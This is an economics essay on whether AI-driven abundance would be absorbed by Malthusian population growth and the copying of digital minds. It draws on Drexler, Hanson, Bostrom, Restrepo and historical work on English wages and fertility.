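# Malthusian and replicator dynamics under AI-generated abundance

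## The promise of abundance and the objection from reproduction

Malthusian dynamics occur when a population grows until it has absorbed every gain in output, so that income per head returns to a fixed level. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), the English economist who wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a history blog, reduces the essay to the claim that the resources that sustain people grow linearly while population grows exponentially, so population soon reaches the limit of resources, where poverty checks it. Replicator dynamics, a related but separate concept, describe how the shares of different kinds in a population change when some kinds grow faster than others.

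Some writers on advanced AI forecast abundance, meaning a large rise in output relative to what the existing population needs or uses, and hope that rival parties would then have enough to share. The objection is that software is easy to copy. If minds or agents can multiply as fast as someone can pay for the hardware, they may use up the gain and leave everyone with about as little to spare as before.

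The answer bears on who will hold power. In a distributed outcome, many independent parties hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to stop any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for managing the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions instead of building radical new ones. Such institutions are presumably easier to run among parties that have slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to survive and keep their position.

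### Why abundance should make sharing cheap

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the hopeful argument in a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and again in an article of the same title (Drexler, 2024). Economists call a change Pareto-preferred when it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" to describe accessible futures in which nearly everyone gains a great deal.

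He starts from a fixed stock of resources, where one party's gain is the other's loss. He measures value by the logarithm of resources, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, a modest rise in the total does little to reassure either party. If two parties start with 1 unit each, the total grows by half to 3 units, and one of them takes 90 per cent, the other falls from 1 unit to 0.3. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, to 2,000, the same split leaves the other party with 200.

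Drexler adds that greed is risky, since a party that tries to take everything invites a fight. He gives no odds, but a simple calculation shows when the gamble would be worthwhile. Suppose two parties start with 1 unit each and value resources logarithmically. Each can accept an equal share or gamble for the whole, and a losing gambler keeps 1 unit, which is worth ln 1 = 0. After thousandfold growth, an equal share is worth ln 1,000 = 6.9 and the whole is worth ln 2,000 = 7.6, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 91 per cent. If resources merely double, an equal share is worth 0.69 and the whole 1.39, so the chance need only be above 50 per cent. For growth by a factor *g*, the break-even chance is ln *g* / ln(2*g*).

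| Growth in total resources | Value of an equal share | Value of taking everything | Gamble pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 3.00 | 77% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.60 | 91% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13.82 | 14.51 | 95% |

The prize for winning is ln 2, or 0.69, in every row, because the winner always ends up with twice an equal share. Only the stake grows, because a loser forgoes an ever larger guaranteed amount. This matters for a standard complaint. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, objects that people do not stop wanting more once they have "enough", and that Drexler was wrong to expect them to. That seems a fair reply to some of Drexler's looser remarks about plenty. It does not refute the logarithmic argument, though, since a party with 1,000 units can want the second thousand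 quite badly and still find the risk too high.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss, and Drexler names some of them himself. He says in a footnote to the 2024 article that the argument needs decision-makers to face what is in effect a single step to vast wealth. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If parties take these one at a time, and a loser keeps what it held before each doubling, the break-even chance in the table is 50 per cent at every step instead of 91 per cent. Drexler also grants that competition for status limits how far goals can align, and calls the wish for power over others "problematic". A party with a long enough technological lead might also think its chance of success exceeded 91 per cent. Fear of ruin, however, makes a grab less attractive. If failure leaves a party with 0.1 units instead of 1, the break-even chance rises from 91 to 93 per cent after thousandfold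 growth, and from 50 to 81 per cent after a doubling.

### The objection

The sum above leaves out how many members each party has. Suppose that by the time a party holds its 1,000 units, it also has a thousand times as many members. Each member then has 1 unit, and since ln 1 = 0, the gain has vanished. If 1 unit each is just enough for the party to maintain its numbers, the party is at subsistence. *My Critique Of Drexler* says in passing that sudden advanced nanotechnology would raise income per person enormously, "at least until population levels could catch up."

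Drexler had raised the problem long before in Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a 1991 book he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. It argues that low birth rates in rich populations today do not show that wealth will stabilise population, because populations are not uniform. If 99 per cent of people respond to wealth by having fewer children, but a 1 per cent minority with different values grows by 5 per cent a year, that minority becomes the majority in 95 years. In a thousand years it would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 × 10²¹, resources permitting. A thousandfold increase in abundance is small by comparison, since a population growing at 5 per cent a year multiplies by a thousand in about 142 years.

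One reply to this objection is that humans reproduce slowly. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) accepted that natural selection would eventually favour people whose values lead to maximal growth, but thought that the economy would soon be growing faster than humans can breed. He then argued that this protection would disappear with digital minds, which run as software and can be copied by their owners or by themselves. He was writing about minds made by scanning a human brain, which he called uploads and later writers call emulations. A copy of an adult needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware and someone will pay for it. Subsistence for such a mind is roughly the cost of its hardware and energy, which could be far below the cost of keeping a human alive.

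In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists avoiding "undesirable evolutionary pathways" among the things a singleton could do and a group of independent powers perhaps could not. A singleton could deliberately change which traits lead to reproductive success. He also cites Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which competitors burn up the resources they are racing for unless a singleton prevents it. He warns that a singleton is dangerous, because if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. But if he is right that only a singleton can stop the evolutionary process, abundance is a poor foundation for a future in which power stays distributed.

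### Wages, population and selection

People who raise the objection often combine three different claims, sometimes in the same sentence. The first is about wages, which are the price of labour. The second, the Malthusian claim, is about the income of a whole population, from whatever source. The third is about which kinds of agent come to predominate. Hanson combines the first two in *Re: overpopulation - more*, an old post to the Extropians mailing list, when he writes of "the primary Malthusian prediction, of subsistence wages".

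The first claim is that competition among copies pushes the wage for any job down to the cost of one more copy. Hanson told Gizmodo that this cost consists of the rent and running cost of the hardware, a per-copy share of the training bill, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. Very few workers would need to be willing to copy themselves for this to happen. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who keeps agreeing to new copies of herself as long as they can earn more than her minimum, until pay for contract lawyers is close to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Human workers could do worse than their digital rivals, because food and housing may cost more than computer hardware. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, raises that possibility for artificial general intelligence, which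 his publisher, Epoch AI, defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks.

If that happened, it would ruin anyone who lives by work alone, but it would not make the world poor. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, and he thought that people with a reasonable mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. He was less sure that people would diversify, or that politicians would compensate those who had not. In the two-party example, the 1,000 units are holdings, so a collapse in wages leaves them intact and makes hired help cheaper.

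The population claim is much stronger. It holds that numbers grow until income per head from every source, including rents and profits, is at subsistence. Cheap labour is not enough to cause this, because owners would also have to turn their rents into more copies or lose them to someone who does. Hanson describes two limits at which population growth might stop. One is a "values limit", where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Stopping there leaves slack, possibly a lot of it. The other is a "subsistence limit", where a still poorer life would reduce an upload's productivity so much that it could not earn enough to pay even for that life. Growth that reaches this limit uses up the abundance.

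If the population claim were true, each member of each party would be back at ln 1 = 0, and the argument that sharing requires little sacrifice would fail. The result would not necessarily be a bad world. Hanson thought that the copies' lower wealth "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", since their choice showed that they preferred many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. That inference seems hasty, because he also expects lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. If lenders chose these people for their willingness to live on little, their preferences are weak evidence that living on little is fine.

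Selection does not require poverty. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, or causes others to make them, where the copies inherit its traits. An AI model that a company duplicates because the duplicates earn money fits the definition, regardless of what, if anything, the model wants. Drexler stresses in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that AI, unlike every earlier intelligence, did not arise through biological evolution, and he pictures it as services that do set tasks within set budgets. The selection claim is that whatever expands fastest comes to make up most of the population. In the 1991 example, the fast-growing minority outnumbers everyone else after 95 years. Everyone else then makes up a smaller share of the population but may be exactly as rich as before. They lose wealth too if the newcomers can take it from them, or if a government keeps dividing all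 resources equally while reproduction stays unrestricted. *Limits and Downsides* treats this second case as fatal, because each newcomer shrinks everyone's share of resources until the shares no longer sustain life.

Hanson expects selection to reward the lineages with the highest long-run financial return, which is not the same as favouring misery. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, but so, eventually, do those who copy themselves excessively for pleasure and neglect to invest. He expects selection to eliminate spending on "frills", his word for consumption that does not pay for itself in later productivity. A lineage could therefore be very rich and still take days off only when they raised output.

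Hanson also uses selection to argue that low wages would fall to subsistence level. Reluctance to copy would halt growth at a values limit, but those who are reluctant leave few copies, so the limit would stop holding after many rounds of copying. Someone could accept all his claims about wages and still doubt this step, for instance because owners who don't want to fill the world with copies might keep control of copying.

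Selection could undermine the table of odds as well. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution should favour values that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, with each extra unit of wealth counting the same until holdings approach the wealth of the entire world. If a party in the example values wealth this way, rather than by its logarithm, the odds it needs are lower. After thousandfold growth, an equal share is worth 1,000 and the whole is worth 2,000, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning is above roughly 50 per cent. After a doubling, the threshold is 33 per cent, and no amount of growth raises it above 50. The true threshold might be somewhat higher, because the prize is the entire world's wealth, and Hanson expects extra units to count for less near that point. Still, Drexler's figure of 91 per cent depends on parties valuing resources more or less as present-day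 humans do.

How much a shrinking share matters depends on security. Drexler holds that stable defence is possible even between very unequal parties, so that one party's resources need not threaten another, though he omits the full argument and says the topic needs further work. If he is right, a party that declines to multiply can keep its 1,000 units and enjoy them. Otherwise, it has to keep pace with whoever expands fastest, which uses up slack and could leave it with nothing to spare even if it holds 1,000 units.

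## The Malthusian model and how human populations left it

The Malthusian claim, that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence, follows from two assumptions. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, identify them as a positive effect of living standards on population growth, and diminishing returns to labour because the supply of land is fixed. Write y for income per head, A for the level of technology, X for the amount of land and L for the population. Then

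y = A(X/L)^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. With α = 1/3, doubling the population on the same land cuts income per head by about 21 per cent.

Population growth, n(y), rises with income and is zero at some income y*, which is subsistence. Above y* the population grows, which lowers income. Below y* it shrinks, which raises income, so the process comes to rest only at y*. Setting y equal to y* and solving for L gives the population at that point:

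L* = X(A/y*)^(1/α)

With α = 1/3 the exponent is 3, so doubling A multiplies the eventual population by eight. Income per head doubles immediately. More children then survive, and the population grows until eight times as many people share the same land. By then, crowding has halved income per head, returning it to y*. Ashraf and Galor treat technology as a multiplier on land instead of on output, so in their version doubling technology only doubles the population. Income per head ends up unchanged in both versions.

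Subsistence in this sense need not mean hunger. Ashraf and Galor assume that each child has one parent and that parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children, so the population holds steady when each adult can afford exactly one surviving child. Long-run income is then the cost of a child divided by that fraction, and does not depend on technology or land. Halving the cost of a new member of the population therefore halves long-run income, which is why the cheap copying of digital minds worries people who reason from this model.

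### The escape condition

The model so far assumes that technology improves only once. If it keeps improving at a rate g, income per head grows at g − αn, so it rises whenever the population grows more slowly than g/α. Income per head therefore rises until n(y) reaches g/α, then stays constant at a level above subsistence. If the population can never grow that fast, income per head rises indefinitely.

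The table gives the population growth that would cancel out various rates of technical progress, and the number of surviving children per woman that this growth requires, assuming 30-year generations.

| Technical progress per year | Population growth that cancels it (α = 1/2) | Children per woman | Population growth that cancels it (α = 1/3) | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.3 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
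| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 1.5% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.6 | 3.0% | 4.9 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 6.6 | 6.0% | 12.1 |

Families of ordinary size could absorb all the progress in the first two rows. In the last row, with α = 1/3, women would have to average twelve children who live to adulthood to absorb the progress. Slow human reproduction is therefore enough for escape when technology improves by 2 per cent a year, but not when it improves by 0.2 per cent.

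### Testing the model on the past

Denser societies may also invent more, so a fair test needs a measure of technology that does not depend on population. Ashraf and Galor use the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming, on the theory that an early start gave a lasting technological lead. As a further check on cause and effect, they use only the variation in when farming began that is explained by the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in the region in prehistoric times.

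Across 147 countries, those that started farming earlier and those with better land tended to have denser populations in the year 1500. Income estimates for that year exist for only 31 of them. Within those 31, a 1 per cent longer history of farming goes with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per head. For a 1 per cent improvement in land, the figures are 0.58 and 0.04 per cent. The model predicts no effect on income per head, and neither income figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

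The estimate for income is less certain than the one for density. The standard error on the 0.16 is 0.14, so the true figure could be around 0.4, and the estimate rises to 0.28 when Ashraf and Galor weight countries by population. The sample was also too small for them to repeat the check with wild species. Their income data come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and they discuss the possibility that he filled some gaps by assuming that Malthus was right, though Maddison said he had not. Even 0.4 would be less than a third of the effect on density, so most of the gain from better technology seems to have gone into larger populations rather than higher incomes.

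Comparing countries shows where populations ended up, but little about how fast they got there. The best evidence on speed comes from England. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) combines English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 the economy was almost exactly where it had been in 1300. The equation for y implies this return if A hardly changes for three centuries, and the paper's estimate of productivity growth before 1600 is zero. Its estimates after that are about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

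The Black Death also helps measure α, because the disease changed the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. In an earlier working paper, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) compare the decades before and after it and estimate α at 0.70. With their fuller model, which adds capital, they estimate 0.54 for the period before industrialisation.

So crowding lowered wages a good deal. The other half of the Malthusian mechanism, the response of births and deaths to income, was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it in two ways. If they assume that people worked the same number of days every year, a 161 per cent rise in wages between 1270 and 1440 sped up population growth by only about 3 per cent per decade, and the margin of error includes no response. If they allow the number of days to vary, a doubling of income adds 6 percentage points per decade to population growth.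 After a plague, the population would take 356 years to recover half its losses on the first estimate and 115 years on the second. They cite two earlier studies that found 107 and 431 years.

If Drexler's thousandfold gain had reached medieval England all at once, with no progress afterwards, income would have taken about 380 years to fall to twice subsistence at the faster estimate and nearly 1,200 years at the slower one. The 380-year figure is probably too short, because it requires the population to grow by about 6 per cent a year at first, which would take the twelve surviving children per woman shown in the table.

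Weak feedback also lets steady productivity growth keep wages well above subsistence. In the English model, the logarithm of the long-run wage is g/(αγ) plus a constant, where γ is the response of population growth to income. With the second set of estimates, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles the long-run wage compared with no growth, and growth of 6 per cent quadruples it. Bouscasse and colleagues think this explains the golden ages of ancient Greece, Song China and Holland, which other historians have used as evidence against Malthus.

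The near-zero effect on income that Ashraf and Galor found fits with this, because progress before 1500 was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues cite data in which the world's population grew by 0.6 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. If the rest of the world responded to income as England did, sustaining that growth would have required incomes only 7 per cent above subsistence with the stronger response and 22 per cent with the weaker one. A difference of that size would probably not show up in rough income estimates for 31 countries.

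### Coal and falling birth rates

England's escape began with a change in α. Before steam power, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce figures showing that energy use in England and Wales rose from 65 petajoules in 1560 to 1,835 in 1850. Without coal, it would have risen from 58 to 146. As coal replaced energy from fields and forests, the estimated α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860.

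This meant that population growth lowered wages much less. England's population grew by 10.4 per cent a decade between 1740 and 1860. To keep wages level, productivity would have had to grow by about 5 per cent a decade with α at 0.54, but by only about 3 per cent with α at 0.29. Even so, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation of wages in the late eighteenth century to rapid population growth, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains.

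Birth rates then fell as part of the demographic transition, a country's passage from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, describe how the United Nations' forecasters model fertility in three phases: first it is high and stable or rising, then it undergoes a long decline to below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, and finally it fluctuates around a fixed average. Every country has now left the first phase.

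The transition breaks the model's first assumption, because the link between income and fertility turned negative in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that education became more valuable, so parents spent more on each child instead of having more children, and that women gained bargaining power within marriage. Once richer people have fewer children, higher income no longer causes the population growth that would bring it back down. If n falls below zero, income per head can rise even without technical progress.

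English wages could have risen a long way even without this change. On the estimates that allow for varying days of work, α had fallen to 0.22 by 1860, and productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have raised wages 18-fold if births had kept responding to income as before. Wages would then have stopped rising, because population growth of about 2.7 per cent a year is enough to cancel that progress, and human families can reach that rate with between four and five surviving children per woman. At that pace of progress, lasting growth in incomes also required lower fertility.

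### Whether low fertility can last

Low fertility may be temporary if people who want large families pass that preference on to their children. This would be a milder form of the growth Drexler's 1991 chapter describes in a fast-growing minority, spread across the whole population. Collins and Page base their version of the argument on genetics. They define heritability as the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and report that most estimates for fertility in modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. In one Danish cohort, the 8.8 per cent of people with four or more siblings had produced 15.1 per cent of the cohort's children by the end of 1994.

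Before the demographic transition, the heritability of family size seems to have been close to zero, presumably because selection had removed most of the genetic differences that affected it under the old conditions. Contraception and new reasons to want fewer children then allowed other genetic differences to affect family size, such as differences in how strongly people want children or how conscientious they are.

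Collins and Page replace the United Nations' fixed long-run average for fertility with a standard equation from animal and plant breeding. In each generation, average fertility changes by its heritability multiplied by the difference between the number of children in the average child's family and the number the average woman has. The first number is always larger when families vary in size, because big families contain more children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the difference exactly one child. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman with each 30-year generation.

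The effect by 2100 is moderate. World fertility is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and world population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. The baseline figures are from the United Nations' 2017 projections, which are now dated. The sharpest turnaround is in Europe, where the population returns to growth and ends the century at about 800 million, instead of shrinking to 660 million as originally forecast.

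The equation sets no upper limit on fertility, however. It takes a population from 2 children per woman to 5 in ten generations, and the number keeps rising, although rich countries' fertility has mostly fallen over the past half-century. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the forecast also assumes that, without heritability, the fall would soon stop near replacement level, whereas other work expects it to go far lower. An earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), took a recent rise in rich-country fertility for the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but fertility in those countries then fell. Less than one generation of evidence hardly refutes a theory about many generations, but it does show that changes in how people live can easily outweigh selection in the short term.

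Culture can lower fertility or raise it. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who take their preferences from their parents and their lifestyles from role models. As Collins and Page summarise it, fertility stays high at first because there is no low-fertility lifestyle to imitate. Once one appears, it spreads quickly and births collapse. People who want many children anyway then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers, but this takes generations, longer than the collapse did. If new ways of living that compete with parenthood keep appearing, selection may never catch up.

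Some children also leave the community they were born into. A religious community averaging four surviving children per couple would double every generation if all of them stayed, but would shrink by a tenth if only 45 per cent did. To grow at 5 per cent a year for centuries, Drexler's minority would have to keep nearly everyone or have enough children to make up for those who leave.

Parents and children resemble each other only modestly in how many children they have. Rotering (2017) describes the correlations in modern low-fertility populations as widespread but weak, and *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* reports that they are usually small in poorer countries too. They may be getting stronger. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, which uses surveys from 40 developing countries, finds that the correlation between mothers and daughters weakens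 early in the transition and strengthens later, when it starts to slow the further decline in fertility. Small families also seem to have fewer descendants in the long run, although Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) find in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* that those descendants are richer.

There therefore seems to be a decent case for some eventual upward pressure on fertility, but a much weaker one for a return to Malthusian incomes. At 2.21 children per woman, population grows by under 0.2 per cent a year, and with α = 1/3 technology needs to improve by only about 0.06 per cent a year to keep incomes level. If technology improved by 2 per cent a year, population growth would cancel its effect on incomes only at twelve children per woman, which fertility rising by 0.3 per generation would take about a thousand years to reach. If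 technology stopped improving, however, g/α would be zero, and 2.21 children per woman would be enough to start incomes falling.

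## Why copying minds would push wages toward the cost of hardware

English wages stayed high for generations after the Black Death because human populations recover slowly. A population of digital minds could grow much faster. Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book on an economy of brain emulations, describes training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times.

Suppose human workers earn $50 an hour, and an equally good digital worker costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and any licence fee for the software. Whoever makes the first copy makes a profit of $48 an hour, which is a strong reason to make a second. Each copy adds to the supply of labour, so employers pay a little less for the next hour of work. People keep making copies until an hour of work earns $2, when another copy would not cover its costs. Economists call this free entry. It drives down human pay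 too, because employers can get the same work from a copy for $2 an hour.

The number of copies needed to push the wage down to the cost of hardware depends on how steeply the wage falls as the labour supply grows. If the wage varies as L^(-1/3), where L is the supply of labour, eight times as much labour halves the wage. Cutting the wage by a factor of 25 then takes 25³ = 15,625 times as much labour, or about 14 doublings. Copying software takes moments, but somebody still has to build the machines to run the copies. Until there are enough machines, a copy earns more than it costs to run, and much of the difference probably goes to the owners of scarce hardware, who can raise their rents.

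Training adds little to the hourly cost of each copy at this scale. A $1 billion training run, shared among a million copies that each worked 8,000 hours, would add 12.5 cents an hour.

The exponent of one-third assumes an economy in which labour earns two-thirds of output and the supply of everything else is fixed. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses numbers that give labour a much smaller role. With other inputs fixed, the wage then varies as L^(-3/4) and falls to $2 when labour grows 73-fold. If investors also build factories and other capital until the return on them falls back to its original level, the wage varies as L^(-1/2), and labour must grow 625-fold to bring it down to $2.

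### Could the owners of the software limit copying?

A company that owned the only software able to do the work would want to limit the number of copies it licensed so that it could charge more for each. Hanson anticipated this in 1994, when he compared trained uploads to commercial software. He expected some uploads to sell their labour well above running cost to recover the cost of training, and thought that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make.

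If the wage varies as L^(-e), with e below 1, a single owner maximizes profit by charging the running cost divided by (1 − e) for an hour of work. With *n* equal rivals, each choosing how many copies to run while taking the others' numbers as given, the divisor is (1 − e/n). The table applies these formulas to the $2 copy. The figures exclude competition from humans, which would lower the prices somewhat.

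| How the wage varies with labour | Growth in labour under free entry | Wage with one owner | Wage with two rival owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| L^(-1/3) | 15,625-fold | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| L^(-1/2) | 625-fold | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| L^(-3/4) | 73-fold | $8.00 | $3.20 |

Even a complete monopoly therefore leaves wages far below $50. The monopolist gets rich from the licence fees, but a human who has to compete at $3 or $8 an hour is not much better off than one competing at $2. A second supplier would remove most of the markup, and so would piracy, which Hanson thought could be a big problem because anyone who stole one copy could run millions. A government could keep wages higher by capping the number of copies or taxing them. With a tax of $10 an hour, for example, copying would stop when the wage fell to $12.

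### Scarce hardware and cheap hardware

Free entry makes the wage equal to the cost of running a copy, but the cost could rise to meet the wage. If nobody could build more machines, the rent on a machine that can do $50 of work an hour would rise to $50 an hour, and wages would not have to fall.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, analyses something close to this case. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. He assumes that the stock of compute then grows without limit. Compute eventually takes on all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for output to keep growing, or else become ever more valuable. His likely examples include producing energy and advancing science. In the simplest version, where all work is of this kind, output is

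Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))

where Q is the stock of compute, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, H(s) is the number of people with skill *s*, and CEU(s) is the compute it would take to replace one of them at the most demanding task they can do. Each person earns A × CEU(s), the value of the compute that their work saves. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 100 units of compute, and each unit adds 50 cents to output, that person earns $50 an hour whether the economy has grown tenfold or a millionfold.

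Wages stop growing in this economy but do not collapse, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, and the possible long-run total at 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing capacity of today's machines, but only a negligible fraction of the long-run total. Nearly all income would therefore go to the owners of computing capacity.

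Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they were earning outside. This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, because otherwise the zone would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Restrepo concedes this but expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are more doubtful in *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper. They point out that people cannot readily make rare earth minerals out of labour, and that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers for his results to hold.

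Even if Restrepo is right about wages, digital workers could still live at subsistence. A human may live well on $50 an hour, but a digital mind that does the same work on rented hardware has to pay about $50 in rent, because competition sets the wage at the value of the compute the job requires. The digital mind has nothing left over unless it owns its machine.

Hanson's growth model gives a much worse result for anyone who lives by work. He first circulated it in 1998, as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. Investors can build ordinary computers or machine minds, and they build both until the returns are equal. The wage for a unit of machine labour is then

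w = P(I + d)

where P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The formula is just the yearly cost of owning a computer, which consists of interest plus the loss in its resale value. If I and d stay constant, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so wages fall by about 29 per cent a year, while economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. Together, these rates require the number of machine minds to double about every ten months. Over a decade, wages fall 32-fold, output rises about 90-fold, and the number of minds rises nearly 2,900-fold. Output per mind falls 32-fold, but output per human rises almost 80-fold because Hanson lets the human population grow by only 1.5 per cent a year. If humans keep a constant share of the capital, their incomes rise with output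 per human.

The two models disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about what copies need to work with. In Restrepo's economy, compute can do everything essential and nothing else is scarce, so adding compute never runs into a shortage of other inputs. In Hanson's, minds multiply faster than factories and other capital, and returns diminish even when every input grows together, as they would if land were running short. Since real economies use land and metals, Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns seems safer for the long run.

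Hanson's assumption about how fast computer prices fall looks less safe. Thompson and colleagues reproduce figures showing that the yearly improvement in performance per dollar for microprocessors slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. They say that graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If prices fell by 8 per cent a year and Hanson's other numbers stayed the same, wages would fall by 8 per cent a year and the economy would grow by about 14 per cent. Better software could make up some of the difference. Thompson and colleagues say that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware. Those gains are in training, though, and running costs may not have fallen as much.

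### Work that copies do badly

We have assumed so far that a copy can do anything a human can. If an essential job still needs a human, cheap copies in every other job make that human more valuable. For example, bricklayers will be paid very well if there are unlimited digital architects but no digital bricklayers.

Hanson builds this into a version of his model with a range of jobs, each of which makes the others more productive. Computers first take the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage, and human wages can rise for a long time while this happens. Wages fall once humans run out of jobs where their advantage is large enough. Computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years if their price halves every two years, output per human grows by 22 per cent a year, and the human advantage is three times as great in the 75th-percentile job as in the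 25th.

Bottlenecks can also make the eventual fall in wages more abrupt. Restrepo argues that if compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and workers move to the tasks that remain. If compute is plentiful but the software arrives late, workers with the last unautomated skill earn a large premium until someone automates it, and then their pay drops at once to the compute-equivalent level. Hanson made a similar point about uploads in 1994, arguing that delaying them would make the transition more sudden because computers would be cheaper by then.

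Automation might also be possible but too expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. Halving every year cuts a cost about a millionfold in twenty years, so the estimate can only apply to tasks that are extraordinarily expensive to automate now. It has little bearing on a mind that has already learned the job and needs only a machine to run on.

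Some work may not be worth automating. Restrepo's paper calls this an "intriguing possibility" for supplementary work, his term for work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. His examples include hospitality, design and the work of academic economists. Fortune (2026) was less cautious and presented the idea as Restrepo's main message, reporting that most human work "won't be automated" because it isn't important enough. Jobs that stay with humans won't necessarily pay well, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

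Economists often reply to fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Tyler Cowen makes this argument in remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He expects smart machines always to complement some kind of human work, and thinks the very rich will employ personal servants who "earn a fair amount". In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin ask whether an AGI would bother to trade with humans, who might be to it as ants are to us. The hopeful answer is that it would, because even an AGI has other uses for its time.

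The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it guarantees only that some trade takes place. Suppose a copy can write ten letters or clean two rooms in an hour, while a human can write one letter or clean one room. The human has a comparative advantage in cleaning. But if anyone can run another copy for $2 an hour, nobody will pay more than $1 for a clean room, so the human earns at most $1 an hour. Suppose instead that hardware is so scarce that a copy earns $100 an hour writing letters. Diverting it to cleaning costs $50 a room, so a human cleaner can earn up to $50 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects human wages for as long as compute is scarce, and free entry ends that scarcity.

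A stronger objection is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for, so a better robot runner would not be a substitute. Restrepo doubts that many jobs are like this. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He may be right about therapy, where the patient mainly wants to get better, but his argument doesn't apply to sport.

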